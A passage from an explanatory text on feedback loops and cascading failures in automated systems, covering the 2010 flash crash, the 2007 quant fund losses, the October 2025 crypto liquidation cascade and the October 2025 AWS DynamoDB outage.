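Let V be the number of contracts a minute that others would trade if the program were absent, and s the number that the program sells. Suppose fast traders resell each of those contracts k times within the minute. Every resale counts as volume, so the total is V + (1 + k)s. The program sells 9% of the total:

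s = 0.09 × [V + (1 + k)s]

Solving for s gives

s = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

This is the formula x / (1 − g) for a feedback loop, with an initial input x of 0.09V and a loop gain g of 0.09(1 + k). Each pass through the loop takes a minute because the program uses the previous minute's volume. The table assumes V is 10,000 contracts a minute and the program begins by selling 900.

| Resales of each contract (k) | Loop gain | Contracts sold in the 13th minute | Final rate per minute |
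|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1,956 | 1,957 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 4,431 | 4,737 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 11,023 | 90,000 |
| 11 | 1.08 | 19,346 | no limit |

Five resales double the selling rate. The gain reaches 1 when k is about 10.1, and above that the program would keep accelerating until it had sold everything. However, thirteen minutes is too short for the highest rates to develop, because the one-minute delay made the loop slower than the trading around it. An order of 75,000 contracts would also have run out before the program reached those rates.

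How much of this happened is uncertain. At 9% of volume, selling 2,600 contracts a minute means that about 29,000 were being traded each minute, compared with an average of about 5,900 over the previous three days. At that average volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed more than two hours to finish. But it would have sped up on a busy day even if nobody had resold its contracts, because other people were trading more. In the slides for *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, the economist Albert Kyle attributes part of the acceleration to the loop and argues that hot-potato trading probably deepened the temporary fall.

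The program also kept selling as the price fell. A human seller who saw the price drop 3% in a couple of minutes would probably have stopped to find out why, which would have damped the fall. A minimum price in the program's instructions would have had a similar effect.

### What the account records show

Many investors blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this with confidential records that identify the buying and selling accounts in every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers picked out the accounts that bought and sold throughout the earlier days while holding little at any time. They classified the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest, fewer than 200, as market makers. Those 16 accounts did 29% of the trading on the day of the crash.

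These intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders' holdings peaked at about 4,000 and the market makers' at about 1,500. The fund was selling 75,000, which the intermediaries could have absorbed only by taking far more risk than they normally did.

Kirilenko and colleagues then examined how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. On the earlier days, high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, while market makers did the opposite. The difference probably comes from speed, as high-frequency traders often took the last few orders at a price just before it moved. They made 34% of all sales that filled waiting buy orders, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped.

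The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the statistical test detected no change in the high-frequency traders' pattern. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues remarked that a reader given four unlabelled charts of these traders' holdings could not tell which day was 6 May.

Yet the same behaviour did more harm than usual. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. On a normal day there would have been plenty of buyers for a sale of that size, but by the time of the pause the whole order book held buy orders for only about 1,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues gave this harm more weight in a 2011 draft, where they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had "exacerbated market volatility". In the published article, they emphasised that the traders'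 behaviour did not change. The two findings are compatible because a trading rule that is harmless in a liquid market can do damage in an illiquid one.

The 2011 draft also shows that others were selling heavily too. During the 13 minutes of falling prices, accounts selling to build large positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, about 15 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous days. Accounts buying for the same purpose took only about 50,000. The fund's 35,000 contracts were less than half of the selling but slightly more than the difference between the two groups. Without the fund's program, buying and selling might have roughly balanced, if everyone else had traded the same way.

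### Could one seller have done it?

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, think that conventional reasoning underestimates how much large sales move prices in busy markets. By that reasoning, selling 1% of a market's value lowers prices by 1%, so they calculate that the $4.1 billion sale should have lowered American stock prices by only 0.03%. But they estimate that one day of trading in index futures contains as much activity as 225 days of trading in a typical, less liquid stock. Selling 5% of a day's volume in the futures is therefore comparable to selling 5% of the stock's volume every day for 225 days.

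Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, fitted to about 400,000 orders in individual stocks, predicts a fall of 0.61%. The actual fall between 2:40 and 2:45 was 5.12%, more than eight times as large. The formula assumes that sellers trade at a prudent pace, but the program sold about 15 times faster than earlier sellers of similar amounts. If the temporary effect on price grows in proportion to speed, as in one of their models, the predicted fall becomes about 9%. The program's speed could therefore explain why prices fell more than the formula predicts, but this is only rough support because the adjusted estimate is far too high.

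Eric Hunsader, chief executive of the market data company Nanex, rejected the official account. He blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, exhausting ten levels of buy orders. The prices of related funds and shares then had to change at once, and he argued that the resulting flood of data overwhelmed the systems processing it. Even on this account, the contracts came from the fund's program. Hunsader may have identified an important step in the cascade, but he did not show that it would have occurred without the earlier ones.

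Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of SPY trades reached the public with a growing delay, which began at about the same time as the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required a label marking the trades as late, and prices started to recover almost immediately afterwards. Traders who saw stale prices may have withdrawn until they could trust the data again. The heavy trading may instead have caused the delay, in which case the delay was only a symptom. Aldrich and colleagues left the question open.

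### Fragmented markets

American shares trade on many exchanges, and stock index futures trade separately in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) suggest in *The flash crash* that the crash became so severe because the links between these markets broke.

*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) explains the crash as a breakdown of arbitrage between markets. Normally, arbitrageurs buy from a large seller in one market and quickly resell in others, which connects the seller to buyers in those markets. If they stop, the seller reaches only local buyers, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them. Menkveld found that prices for the same security in different markets drifted unusually far apart seconds before the crash, both for S&P 500 products and for the 31 individual stocks that fell most heavily. Other researchers found a different warning sign in VPIN, a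 measure of one-sided trading, which was abnormal in the hours before the crash.

The timing supports only part of this explanation. Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY to about 2:44:27, more than two minutes after the steep fall began, so it cannot have started the fall, although it may have made its last minute much worse. They call their evidence suggestive.

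Aldrich and colleagues found that until the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange near New York responded to price changes in Chicago within about 8 milliseconds, much as usual. They stopped responding after the pause, and the normal connection did not return until about 2:55. For roughly three minutes during the recovery, SPY cost the equivalent of five or more index points more than the futures, which should have been an easy profit for arbitrageurs. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that these traders had reached their risk limits. They had been buying futures and selling SPY throughout the decline, and profiting from the gap would have required more of the same trades. If so, each firm's sensible limit on its own risk helped to disconnect the markets.

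### Navinder Sarao's orders

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. According to the charges, his program typically offered 2,400 contracts for sale, split equally among four prices somewhat above the market, and moved the orders as the market moved. Other traders would see heavy supply and might lower their own prices. An expert for the CFTC presented evidence that such imbalances between buy and sell orders affect prices.

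Aldrich and colleagues tested this by comparing imbalances at different depths of the order book with price changes over the next five seconds, using data from 34 trading days. Adding 2,400 sell orders at the depth Sarao used was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), whereas the market fell by about 500 basis points in the crash. Even the small effect was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May, which could happen if Sarao's program was merely running on a day when prices fell for other reasons. The order book was also similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

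These averages do not rule out an unusual effect on one afternoon. Some trading programs may have monitored the deeper orders and withdrawn because of them, and nobody outside the firms could inspect those programs. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

The fund's program remains the best-supported trigger. Aldrich and colleagues agreed with the regulators that a very fast sale in an already unsettled market is enough to explain the fall. *HFTs and Flash Events* cites Menkveld and Yueshen for the view that the fund alone was not responsible. This is also right, because the same company had sold as many contracts before without a crash, so the outcome depended on the speed of the sale and on how other traders responded.

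### Price limits and halts

Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of CME's parent company, testified to the Senate in May 2010 that CME's markets had functioned properly. The main evidence for this is the five-second pause, which gave buyers time to place orders and interrupted a sequence in which each trade set off the next. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses, followed by an auction that gathers orders and reopens trading at a single price.

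The sudden turn in prices is not clear evidence that the pause worked. Aldrich and colleagues point out that the relabelling of late SPY trades happened at nearly the same time and might also explain the recovery. The pause applied only to the futures and did not contain the damage in the stock market. More than three minutes after it ended, Accenture shares fell to one cent.

Regulators extended circuit breakers to individual shares within weeks. From June 2010, a trial rule paused trading in a large company's stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. But a single mistaken trade could trigger the pause, which came too late to prevent that trade. The SEC also banned the placeholder orders that had produced the one-cent trades.

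The Limit Up-Limit Down system began to replace the trial rule in 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around a stock's average price over the past five minutes. For most large stocks, the band is 5% either way during the main part of the day, so a stock that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Another rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day.

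The first severe test of the new limits came on 24 August 2015. After a large fall in Chinese shares, American index futures fell to their own 5% limit before the stock market opened, so their price could not show how much further investors expected shares to fall. Many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange then opened late. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds, and most of the halts were in the funds.

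The halts interfered with arbitrage. A fund that holds 500 stocks should cost about as much as the stocks do, and traders keep the two prices close by buying the fund when it is cheaper and selling the stocks. They could not do this safely when some stocks had not opened and others had stopped trading, because they could neither calculate the fund's value nor sell all of its holdings. Many withdrew, and investors who were selling at any available price found few buyers. SPY fell by as much as 7.8%. Another fund that tracks the same index, the iShares Core S&P 500, briefly fell by about 26%.

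The price limits would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades, but some of the halts they triggered delayed the recovery. When a fund reopened at too low a price, the band formed around that price, and buyers who pushed the price back towards the fund's true value could trigger another halt.

The market-wide rule did not take effect because it depended on the S&P 500 index, which fell only about 5.3%. The drop was that small partly because the index used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened, and so understated the market's decline.

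These problems are more a reason to coordinate halts better than to abandon them. The market-wide halt rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time. That halt applies to all American shares at once, so traders aren't left with current prices for some shares and not others. After August 2015, the exchanges also changed how individual securities reopen. If orders are still badly out of balance when a halt is due to end, the exchange now extends the halt and widens the range of prices at which the reopening auction can settle.

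## Forced selling by similar traders: August 2007 and October 2025

The mutual fund company that set off the crash of May 2010 chose to sell. In other crashes, many sellers have bought with borrowed money and must sell when prices fall too far. If they hold the same assets, each one's sales lower prices and bring the others closer to having to sell. In August 2007 this happened over several days among American hedge funds (private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people), whose managers could not see how similar their portfolios were. In October 2025 it happened on cryptocurrency exchanges, mostly within an hour.

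### How borrowing turns a loss into a sale

Leverage is the size of an investor's positions divided by the investor's own money. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own, borrows $40 million and buys $50 million of shares. Its leverage is 5, the most its lender allows. If the shares fall 2%, they are worth $49 million. The fund still owes $40 million, so its own money has shrunk to $9 million and its leverage has risen to about 5.4. With $9 million it may hold only $45 million of shares, so it must sell $4 million of shares, four times the $1 million it lost.

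If ten such funds hold the same shares, together they sell $40 million. Suppose this lowers the price by another 1%. That is half the first fall of 2%, so the loop gain is 0.5. The funds must sell again, but less each time, and the price ends a little under 4% below where it started.

With 25 funds, the same first fall would lead to $100 million of sales and a second fall of 2.5%. The gain would be 1.25, so the decline would at first speed up, even though each fund had borrowed the same amount as before. A manager who knows the fund's own leverage but not how many other funds hold the same shares can't tell whether a small loss will fade or grow.

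### The losses of August 2007

The funds that lost most in August 2007 used statistical models to choose shares. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, profiting if the price has fallen. When the whole market falls, a market-neutral fund loses on the shares it owns but gains about as much on those it has sold short.

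Yet in the week of 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost heavily. Newspapers reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which are practically impossible under the usual statistical models.

The funds kept their positions secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) used a simple trading rule as a stand-in for their strategies. Each day, the rule buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, betting that the differences will partly reverse. Each position is proportional to the share's difference from the average. If the average share rose 1% yesterday, the rule sells short a share that rose 3% and buys an equal amount of one that fell 1%.

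Khandani and Lo applied the rule to the daily prices of about 3,700 American shares. They ignored trading costs because they were comparing that week with the rule's normal performance, not estimating what a fund could have earned. The rule's average daily return had dropped from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money went into strategies of this kind. They also had to guess how much the funds had borrowed. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of nearly 8, counting both the shares it owned and those it had sold short.

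| Date in 2007 | Trading rule, leverage of 2 | Trading rule, leverage of 8 | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

At a leverage of 8, the rule lost about 27% in three days. A fund that kept all its positions until Friday evening would have recovered most of that loss. One that cut them on Wednesday or Thursday would have made its losses permanent and missed part of the rebound.

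### The unwinding hypothesis

Khandani and Lo suggest that somebody rapidly sold off, or "unwound", at least one large market-neutral portfolio. The seller may have needed cash because of losses on risky American mortgages. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then reduced their own positions, either as a precaution or because they had reached their lenders' limits, which caused further losses on 8 and 9 August.

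Several details support the forced-selling explanation. The broad index rose on 7 and 8 August, so the first sellers were probably not investors who simply owned shares. The rule's losses were worst in some groups of medium-sized companies. Large statistical funds had most reason to trade these because shares in the smallest companies were too hard to trade in bulk and the largest offered too little profit. Prices probably would not have reversed so sharply on Friday if the strategies had stopped working for some economic reason.

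In a follow-up, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo examined individual trades in the 1,500 companies of a broader index. They found signs that funds had been unwinding positions since July. A short burst of selling began at 10:45 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one lasted from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. on 6 August. The original daily rule had made money on 6 August, so the start of the trouble was not visible in daily prices.

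The market was already less able to absorb such selling. Khandani and Lo estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a share's price as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July. They also simulated a market maker by running the rule on five-minute price changes. The simulated market maker lost a little on 6 and 7 August and far more on the 8th. They suspect that some fast-trading funds that had been acting as market makers then withdrew, as they were free to do. If so, the funds that needed to sell lost some of their usual buyers, much as sellers did in May 2010.

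The timing, the kinds of shares affected and the rebound are good evidence that people were rapidly selling similar portfolios, and no news explains them. The evidence about who sold first and why is much weaker. Khandani and Lo had no records from the funds or their lenders, and called their inferences "indirect, tentative, and speculative". A single firm may have had to sell, or several managers may each have decided to reduce risk without realising how many others held the same positions.

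### Why the funds could not see the danger

No fund could check how much its positions overlapped with other funds', because each treated its portfolio as a trade secret. Large overlaps were likely, however, because managers searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used risk software from the same few suppliers. Their strategies were therefore correlated even without copying. The same can happen with AI agents built on the same model.

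Khandani and Lo illustrate the danger with a deliberately silly strategy of buying all shares with odd identification numbers and selling short those with even ones. If several large funds did this and one quickly closed its positions, the others would lose money, whatever the strategy normally earned. Risk measures based on past prices would not show this danger unless a similar exit had happened before.

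The trading rule's past losses were reassuringly small, never more than 1.62% in a day even in August and September 1998, when the heavily indebted hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. But by 2007 investors had put more money into such strategies, and funds had probably borrowed more. More firms also seem to have held both risky debt and market-neutral share portfolios, so a loss on the debt could lead them to sell the shares.

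At first Khandani and Lo assumed that people in the industry knew what had happened. A year later they thought that even those directly involved "may not have been fully aware" of the wider situation.

### How a crypto exchange closes positions

Much cryptocurrency trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a currency such as bitcoin and never expire. A trader with a long position gains when the price rises, and one with a short position gains when it falls. Traders put up only part of a position's value as collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that some exchanges allow positions worth up to 125 times their collateral (125x leverage), compared with about 10 to 15 times for stock index futures in Chicago.

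An exchange can't wait for a losing trader to send more money, so a program called a liquidation engine closes the position before the collateral runs out. In Chitra's example, a trader puts up $1,000 and takes a $10,000 long position. A 10% fall would use up the $1,000, so the exchange sells when the price has fallen 9%, which leaves $100 to cover the cost of selling. But if the price drops so suddenly that the sale happens 12% down, the loss is $1,200. The trader's $1,000 is gone, and the exchange is $200 short of what it must pay the winning traders.

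Exchanges keep insurance funds for such gaps. If the fund runs out, many use auto-deleveraging, which means closing the positions of winning traders. Most of these exchanges rank traders by profit multiplied by leverage, a formula that the exchange BitMEX adopted in 2016, and close the positions of the highest-ranked traders first.

Auto-deleveraging weakens the selling spiral because the exchange closes losing positions against winning ones instead of sending sell orders to the market. The cost falls on traders who had judged the market correctly. Some may have held short positions to protect other investments, and they lose that protection during the crash.

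### 10 October 2025

At 4:50 p.m. in New York (20:50 UTC) on 10 October 2025, Donald Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Traditional markets had closed for the day, as White notes in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Crypto markets never close, and FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) points out that they lack the automatic halts used in stock markets.

Bitcoin fell by as much as 15%, and some smaller currencies briefly lost more than two thirds of their value, according to *How $3.21B vanished in 60 seconds* by the data company Amberdata. Exchanges forcibly closed $3.21 billion of positions in the worst minute, 21:15 UTC. Of the forced closures that Amberdata counted over 14 hours, 70% took place in the 40 minutes after 20:50. At the start of the period, seven exchanges together had about $54 million of orders to buy bitcoin futures within half a percent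 of the current price, but by 21:27 they had only $170,000.

The total size of the liquidations is uncertain. The usual figure is about $19 billion, which Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) calls a record for one day. AMBCrypto, a news site, gives $19.25 billion and attributes it to CoinGlass, a company that collects data from exchanges. But Amberdata counted $9.89 billion on nine exchanges. These figures measure the value of the positions, not the money their owners lost. In Chitra's example, a trader whose $10,000 position is closed loses at most $1,000.

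Binance, the largest exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, as Garcia Seuma explains in *Where does the criticality live?* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Weekend 'Crypto Black Friday' liquidation cascade* puts liquidations at roughly $2.4 billion on Binance and more than $10 billion on Hyperliquid, a smaller exchange. This difference may reflect what each exchange publishes more than where traders lost their positions.

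Hyperliquid's own records are public and much more reliable. According to Chitra, they show that auto-deleveraging closed about $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives nearly the same total for the day, $2.047 billion. Chitra estimates that the exchange took $45 million to $52 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall.

### The loop gain on one exchange

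*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses the same records to estimate the loop gain for bitcoin futures on Hyperliquid. The loop gain is the fall in price caused by each dollar of forced selling, multiplied by the amount of new forced selling caused by each percentage-point fall in price. During the first half hour, $1 billion of forced selling would have lowered the price by about 3.3%, which would have caused about $195 million of further forced sales, so the loop gain was about 0.2.

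A second calculation gives a similar answer. Forced sales in the open market came to $644 million in the first half hour and had reached $733 million after nearly 16 hours. If the first amount was the original disturbance and the rest came from feedback, the gain was about 0.12. Garcia Seuma concludes that a large outside shock pushed many accounts past their limits almost at once, rather than setting off a slow chain reaction, and that feedback within the exchange added only modestly to the selling.

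This gain was low partly because Hyperliquid has a backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions directly. The backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling. In the worst minute it took $576 million out of $641 million, leaving $64 million for other buyers. If all the forced sales had gone to the open market and each dollar had moved the price by the same amount, the gain would have been roughly 2.7 times as high, or about 0.5. It would probably have been even higher, because each sale moves the price further as buyers run out.

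The estimate also covers only one exchange. Arbitrage links prices across exchanges, so forced sales on Hyperliquid could cause liquidations on Binance, which could lower the price on Hyperliquid again. Nobody has measured the gain of this larger loop. Amberdata's figures suggest that arbitrage between exchanges was working less well than usual during the crash. Perpetual futures involve regular payments between long and short traders, and the rates of these payments differed so much between exchanges that arbitrageurs would normally have traded on the difference.

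### Binance's prices and the dispute over blame

A liquidation engine also needs a price for each trader's collateral, and exchanges differ in where they get it. Many traders on Binance had put up USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, or WBETH and BNSOL, which represent holdings of two other cryptocurrencies. Binance valued these tokens at the prices on its own market. When those prices fell, accounts that relied on the tokens seemed to have too little collateral, and the engine closed their positions. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* quotes the investor Haseeb Qureshi as saying that Binance "started liquidating positions they shouldn't have". At the prices on larger outside markets, some of those accounts would have had enough collateral.

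One wrong price in the shared feed affected every account with the same type of collateral. Losses could also spread within an account. CoinGecko explains that when one pool of collateral supported all of a trader's positions, a loss on one position left less to support the others, and the exchange might then close them all.

Binance denies that its token prices caused the crash. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), it said that the market reached its lowest point at 21:20 or 21:21 UTC and that the tokens lost their value after 21:36. Binance also says that about 75% of the industry's liquidations had happened by then. Amberdata's independent figures support this, as 79% of the liquidations it counted happened before 21:30. The faulty prices therefore made the later part of the crash worse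 but did not start it.

However, Binance admits in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* that parts of its platform failed briefly after 21:18, just before the market's low. According to a later review reported by AMBCrypto, transfers between customers' accounts slowed from 21:18 to 21:51. Traders who needed to add collateral during the worst minutes may not have been able to move their money in time.

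Binance paid affected customers $283 million within days, and Bloomberg puts its total compensation offers at around $600 million. Binance also changed how it prices the three tokens to take account of what holders can redeem them for, and it set a minimum price for USDe in the index.

The argument continued in January 2026, when Star Xu, the head of the rival exchange OKX, blamed the crash on Binance's promotion of USDe with a 12% yearly return. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called accusations against the exchange "far-fetched". Xu's complaint is that the promotion had encouraged too much risk before the crash, so the order of events on 10 October cannot settle it.

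### Secret portfolios and public rules

Hyperliquid's traders could see much more than the funds of 2007, which could not see the overlap in their positions. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes how the exchange publishes its rules for liquidation and auto-deleveraging and carries them out on a system that anyone can read. Every open position is also public, but this transparency did not prevent the October 2025 crash.

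One reason, which Khandani and Lo had already suggested, is that even if all funds agreed to borrow less, each could earn more by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. A trader who sees that a market is crowded faces much the same choice, because cutting their own position gives up profit but barely reduces the danger from everyone else's positions.

Public data is also hard to turn into a forecast. Garcia Seuma tested whether the amount of leverage before a fall, how thin the market was, or the two combined could predict how severe a crypto crash would be, and none did. One promising measure, a map of how much forced selling would begin at each price below the current one, remains untested.

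Hyperliquid's public trading data was more useful after the October 2025 selling than during it. Within a year, researchers had measured the feedback trade by trade, whereas they still have to infer who sold first in August 2007.

Automation had mixed effects. In 2007 a manager with patient lenders could wait, and was better off by Friday for doing so. A trader whose position the engine had closed at 21:15 gained nothing from any later recovery. But the engine's rules also sent most of Hyperliquid's failing bitcoin positions to a buyer that had committed its money in advance. The funds of 2007 had no such buyer, so they sold into the open market until, on the fourth day, enough other investors decided that prices had fallen too far.

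## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, ten days after the crypto crash, a large failure began inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. The traders in the crash had separate accounts and competing interests, whereas AWS owned every part of the system that failed. But the parts were separate programs, each acting automatically on what it could observe, and no controller directed them all.

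The outage started in AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia. Gergely reports in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that the messaging app Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and British taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's website. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, but the initial fault accounted for less than three of them.

### How the addresses disappeared

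To connect to an internet service, a program looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. If DNS returns no address, the program cannot connect, even when the service is running normally. This happened to DynamoDB, a database that many AWS customers use and many other AWS services depend on.

DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which divide incoming requests among its servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two kinds of program that kept the load balancers' addresses up to date. A planner regularly wrote a new plan, which listed the load balancers to use and the share of traffic each should get. An enactor copied the plan into DNS. AWS ran three enactors in separate locations, all doing the same work, so that updates would continue if one failed. Before starting on a plan, an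 enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in force.

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained what went wrong in a talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. To change the addresses for a name, an enactor first had to obtain a lock, which temporarily kept the other two from changing them. An enactor that failed to get the lock waited and tried again. Usually all three enactors lost about equally often, but that night the same one lost several times in a row and fell far behind. With made-up plan numbers similar to Howard's, the sequence was:

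1. The slow enactor confirms that plan 110 is newer than the plan in force and starts to install it.
2. While it waits for locks, the planner writes many more plans, and a second enactor installs plan 145.
3. The slow enactor gets the lock for DynamoDB's main name and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. Its earlier check is now out of date, so nothing prevents this.
4. The second enactor runs its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145, including plan 110.

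Plan 110 was now the live plan, so deleting it at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October removed every address for DynamoDB's main name.

The next update should have repaired the damage quickly, but the missing plan blocked it. Each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could return to that plan if the new one was bad. With the live plan gone, the pointer had no valid target and this step failed. The enactors saved the pointer and installed the new addresses in a single transaction, which succeeds or fails as a whole, so they could not install the addresses either.

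Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) notes that all the mechanisms involved were ones AWS had added to make the system more reliable: the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transaction and the return pointer. This resembles Perrow's account of accidents, in which safeguards add interactions that their designers did not foresee.

After the outage, Howard's team built a formal model, a mathematical description that software can search for harmful sequences of events. The team found that the original design was correct and that later code changes had introduced the flaw. A check repeated after each change might therefore have caught the flaw, which a check at the design stage would have missed. Such repeated checks may be getting easier. The team used Amazon's AI assistant to compare the model with the code, and the assistant found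 the differences that mattered, along with some that were only simplifications in the model.

### Restoring the addresses by hand

Engineers identified DNS as the source of the problem at 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the addresses disappeared. The responsible team had received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. The plans had long computer-generated identifiers instead of simple numbers, which made them hard to compare in the middle of the night. Many repair tools also did not work because they relied on the enactors. The engineers could have restored the addresses without these tools, but fixing some of the tools first saved time.

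Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes longer because computers between them and AWS had stored the empty answer and kept using it until it expired.

The engineers did not yet know the exact sequence of events, but they knew it could happen in any region, so they switched off the planner and enactors worldwide, finishing at 5:38 a.m. AWS could then no longer bring new DynamoDB capacity into use automatically, but Howard said DynamoDB does not need to add capacity urgently. The team corrected the fault, and the automation was running again in every region by 28 October.

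Until 2:25 a.m. this was largely a common-cause failure, because many services stopped together when they lost the same database. Some of the dependencies were surprising. Redshift, a service for analysing data, looked up certain users through a system in Virginia, so for about an hour and a half customers in every AWS region could not run queries with those logins. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because a system that supplied account information was returning invalid data. The designers had prepared only for that system to return nothing.

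### Why the disruption lasted twelve more hours

Three more failures followed, mainly involving EC2, AWS's service for renting out virtual servers. Servers already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones. Times in the table are Pacific.

| What failed | Period | How engineers ended it |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's addresses | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Restored them by hand |
| Server leases | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Limited new work and restarted lease managers |
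| Network updates | 6:21 to 10:36 a.m. | Reduced the load |
| Health checks | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | Switched off automatic removal of capacity |

Programs called lease managers keep track of the physical machines behind EC2. Each manager holds a lease on each of its machines, a temporary record that it must renew every few minutes. AWS cannot start a new virtual server on a machine that has no lease. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the first failure. When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to restore leases across the whole region. This took so long that attempts expired before they were complete, and each expired attempt added another to the queue.

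An office that issues permits could get stuck in the same way. Suppose a clerk can process 100 applications an hour, an application lapses after three hours, and 1,000 people apply at once. The clerk issues 300 permits before the other 700 applications lapse. Those 700 people apply again, but their new forms go beneath the 700 lapsed ones. If the clerk processes the lapsed forms too, the new ones will also lapse before the clerk reaches them, so the clerk will work constantly without ever issuing another permit. But if the office throws away the pile and admits no more than 300 people at a time, the clerk can process the remaining 700 applications in seven hours.

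The engineers solved the lease problem similarly. They had no established procedure for it and first tried several other measures. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming requests and began restarting selected lease managers, which emptied the managers' queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

New servers could now start, but each one needs network settings before it can communicate. The program that distributes these settings had a large backlog from the night, and by 6:21 a.m. it was falling behind, so some of the servers customers started had no working connection.

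The missing settings also disrupted the health checks on AWS's network load balancers. The load balancers test each machine regularly and stop sending traffic to any that fail. They were testing new servers whose settings had not fully arrived, so healthy machines failed some checks and passed others. Machines repeatedly went out of service and came back, which put more load on the health-check system and delayed its tests. The delays triggered another safeguard that took whole groups of machines out of use, leaving some applications with too few machines for their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and all the healthy machines came back into use.

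The later failures formed a cascade. The lease backlog delayed the network settings, and the missing settings made the health checks fail. Restoring DynamoDB could not stop this sequence. Engineers began lifting the limits on new EC2 requests at 11:23 a.m., and EC2 was working normally by 1:50 p.m. Some Redshift customers waited until 4:05 the next morning because automatic replacement of their servers had stalled.

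### How retries keep an overload going

The lease managers' collapse was a metastable failure, an overload that keeps itself going after the event that triggered it has ended. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021) considers the paper important but thinks it exaggerates its novelty, because control engineers and researchers in health care and operations already knew of similar problems.

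Retries are the most familiar cause. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and customers send 700 new ones each second. A customer's program waits two seconds for an answer and tries each request at most three times.

Now the server stops for ten seconds. Every try fails, so after four seconds the server is receiving 700 first tries, 700 second tries and 700 third tries each second, or 2,100 in total. By the end of the ten seconds, 16,800 tries are waiting.

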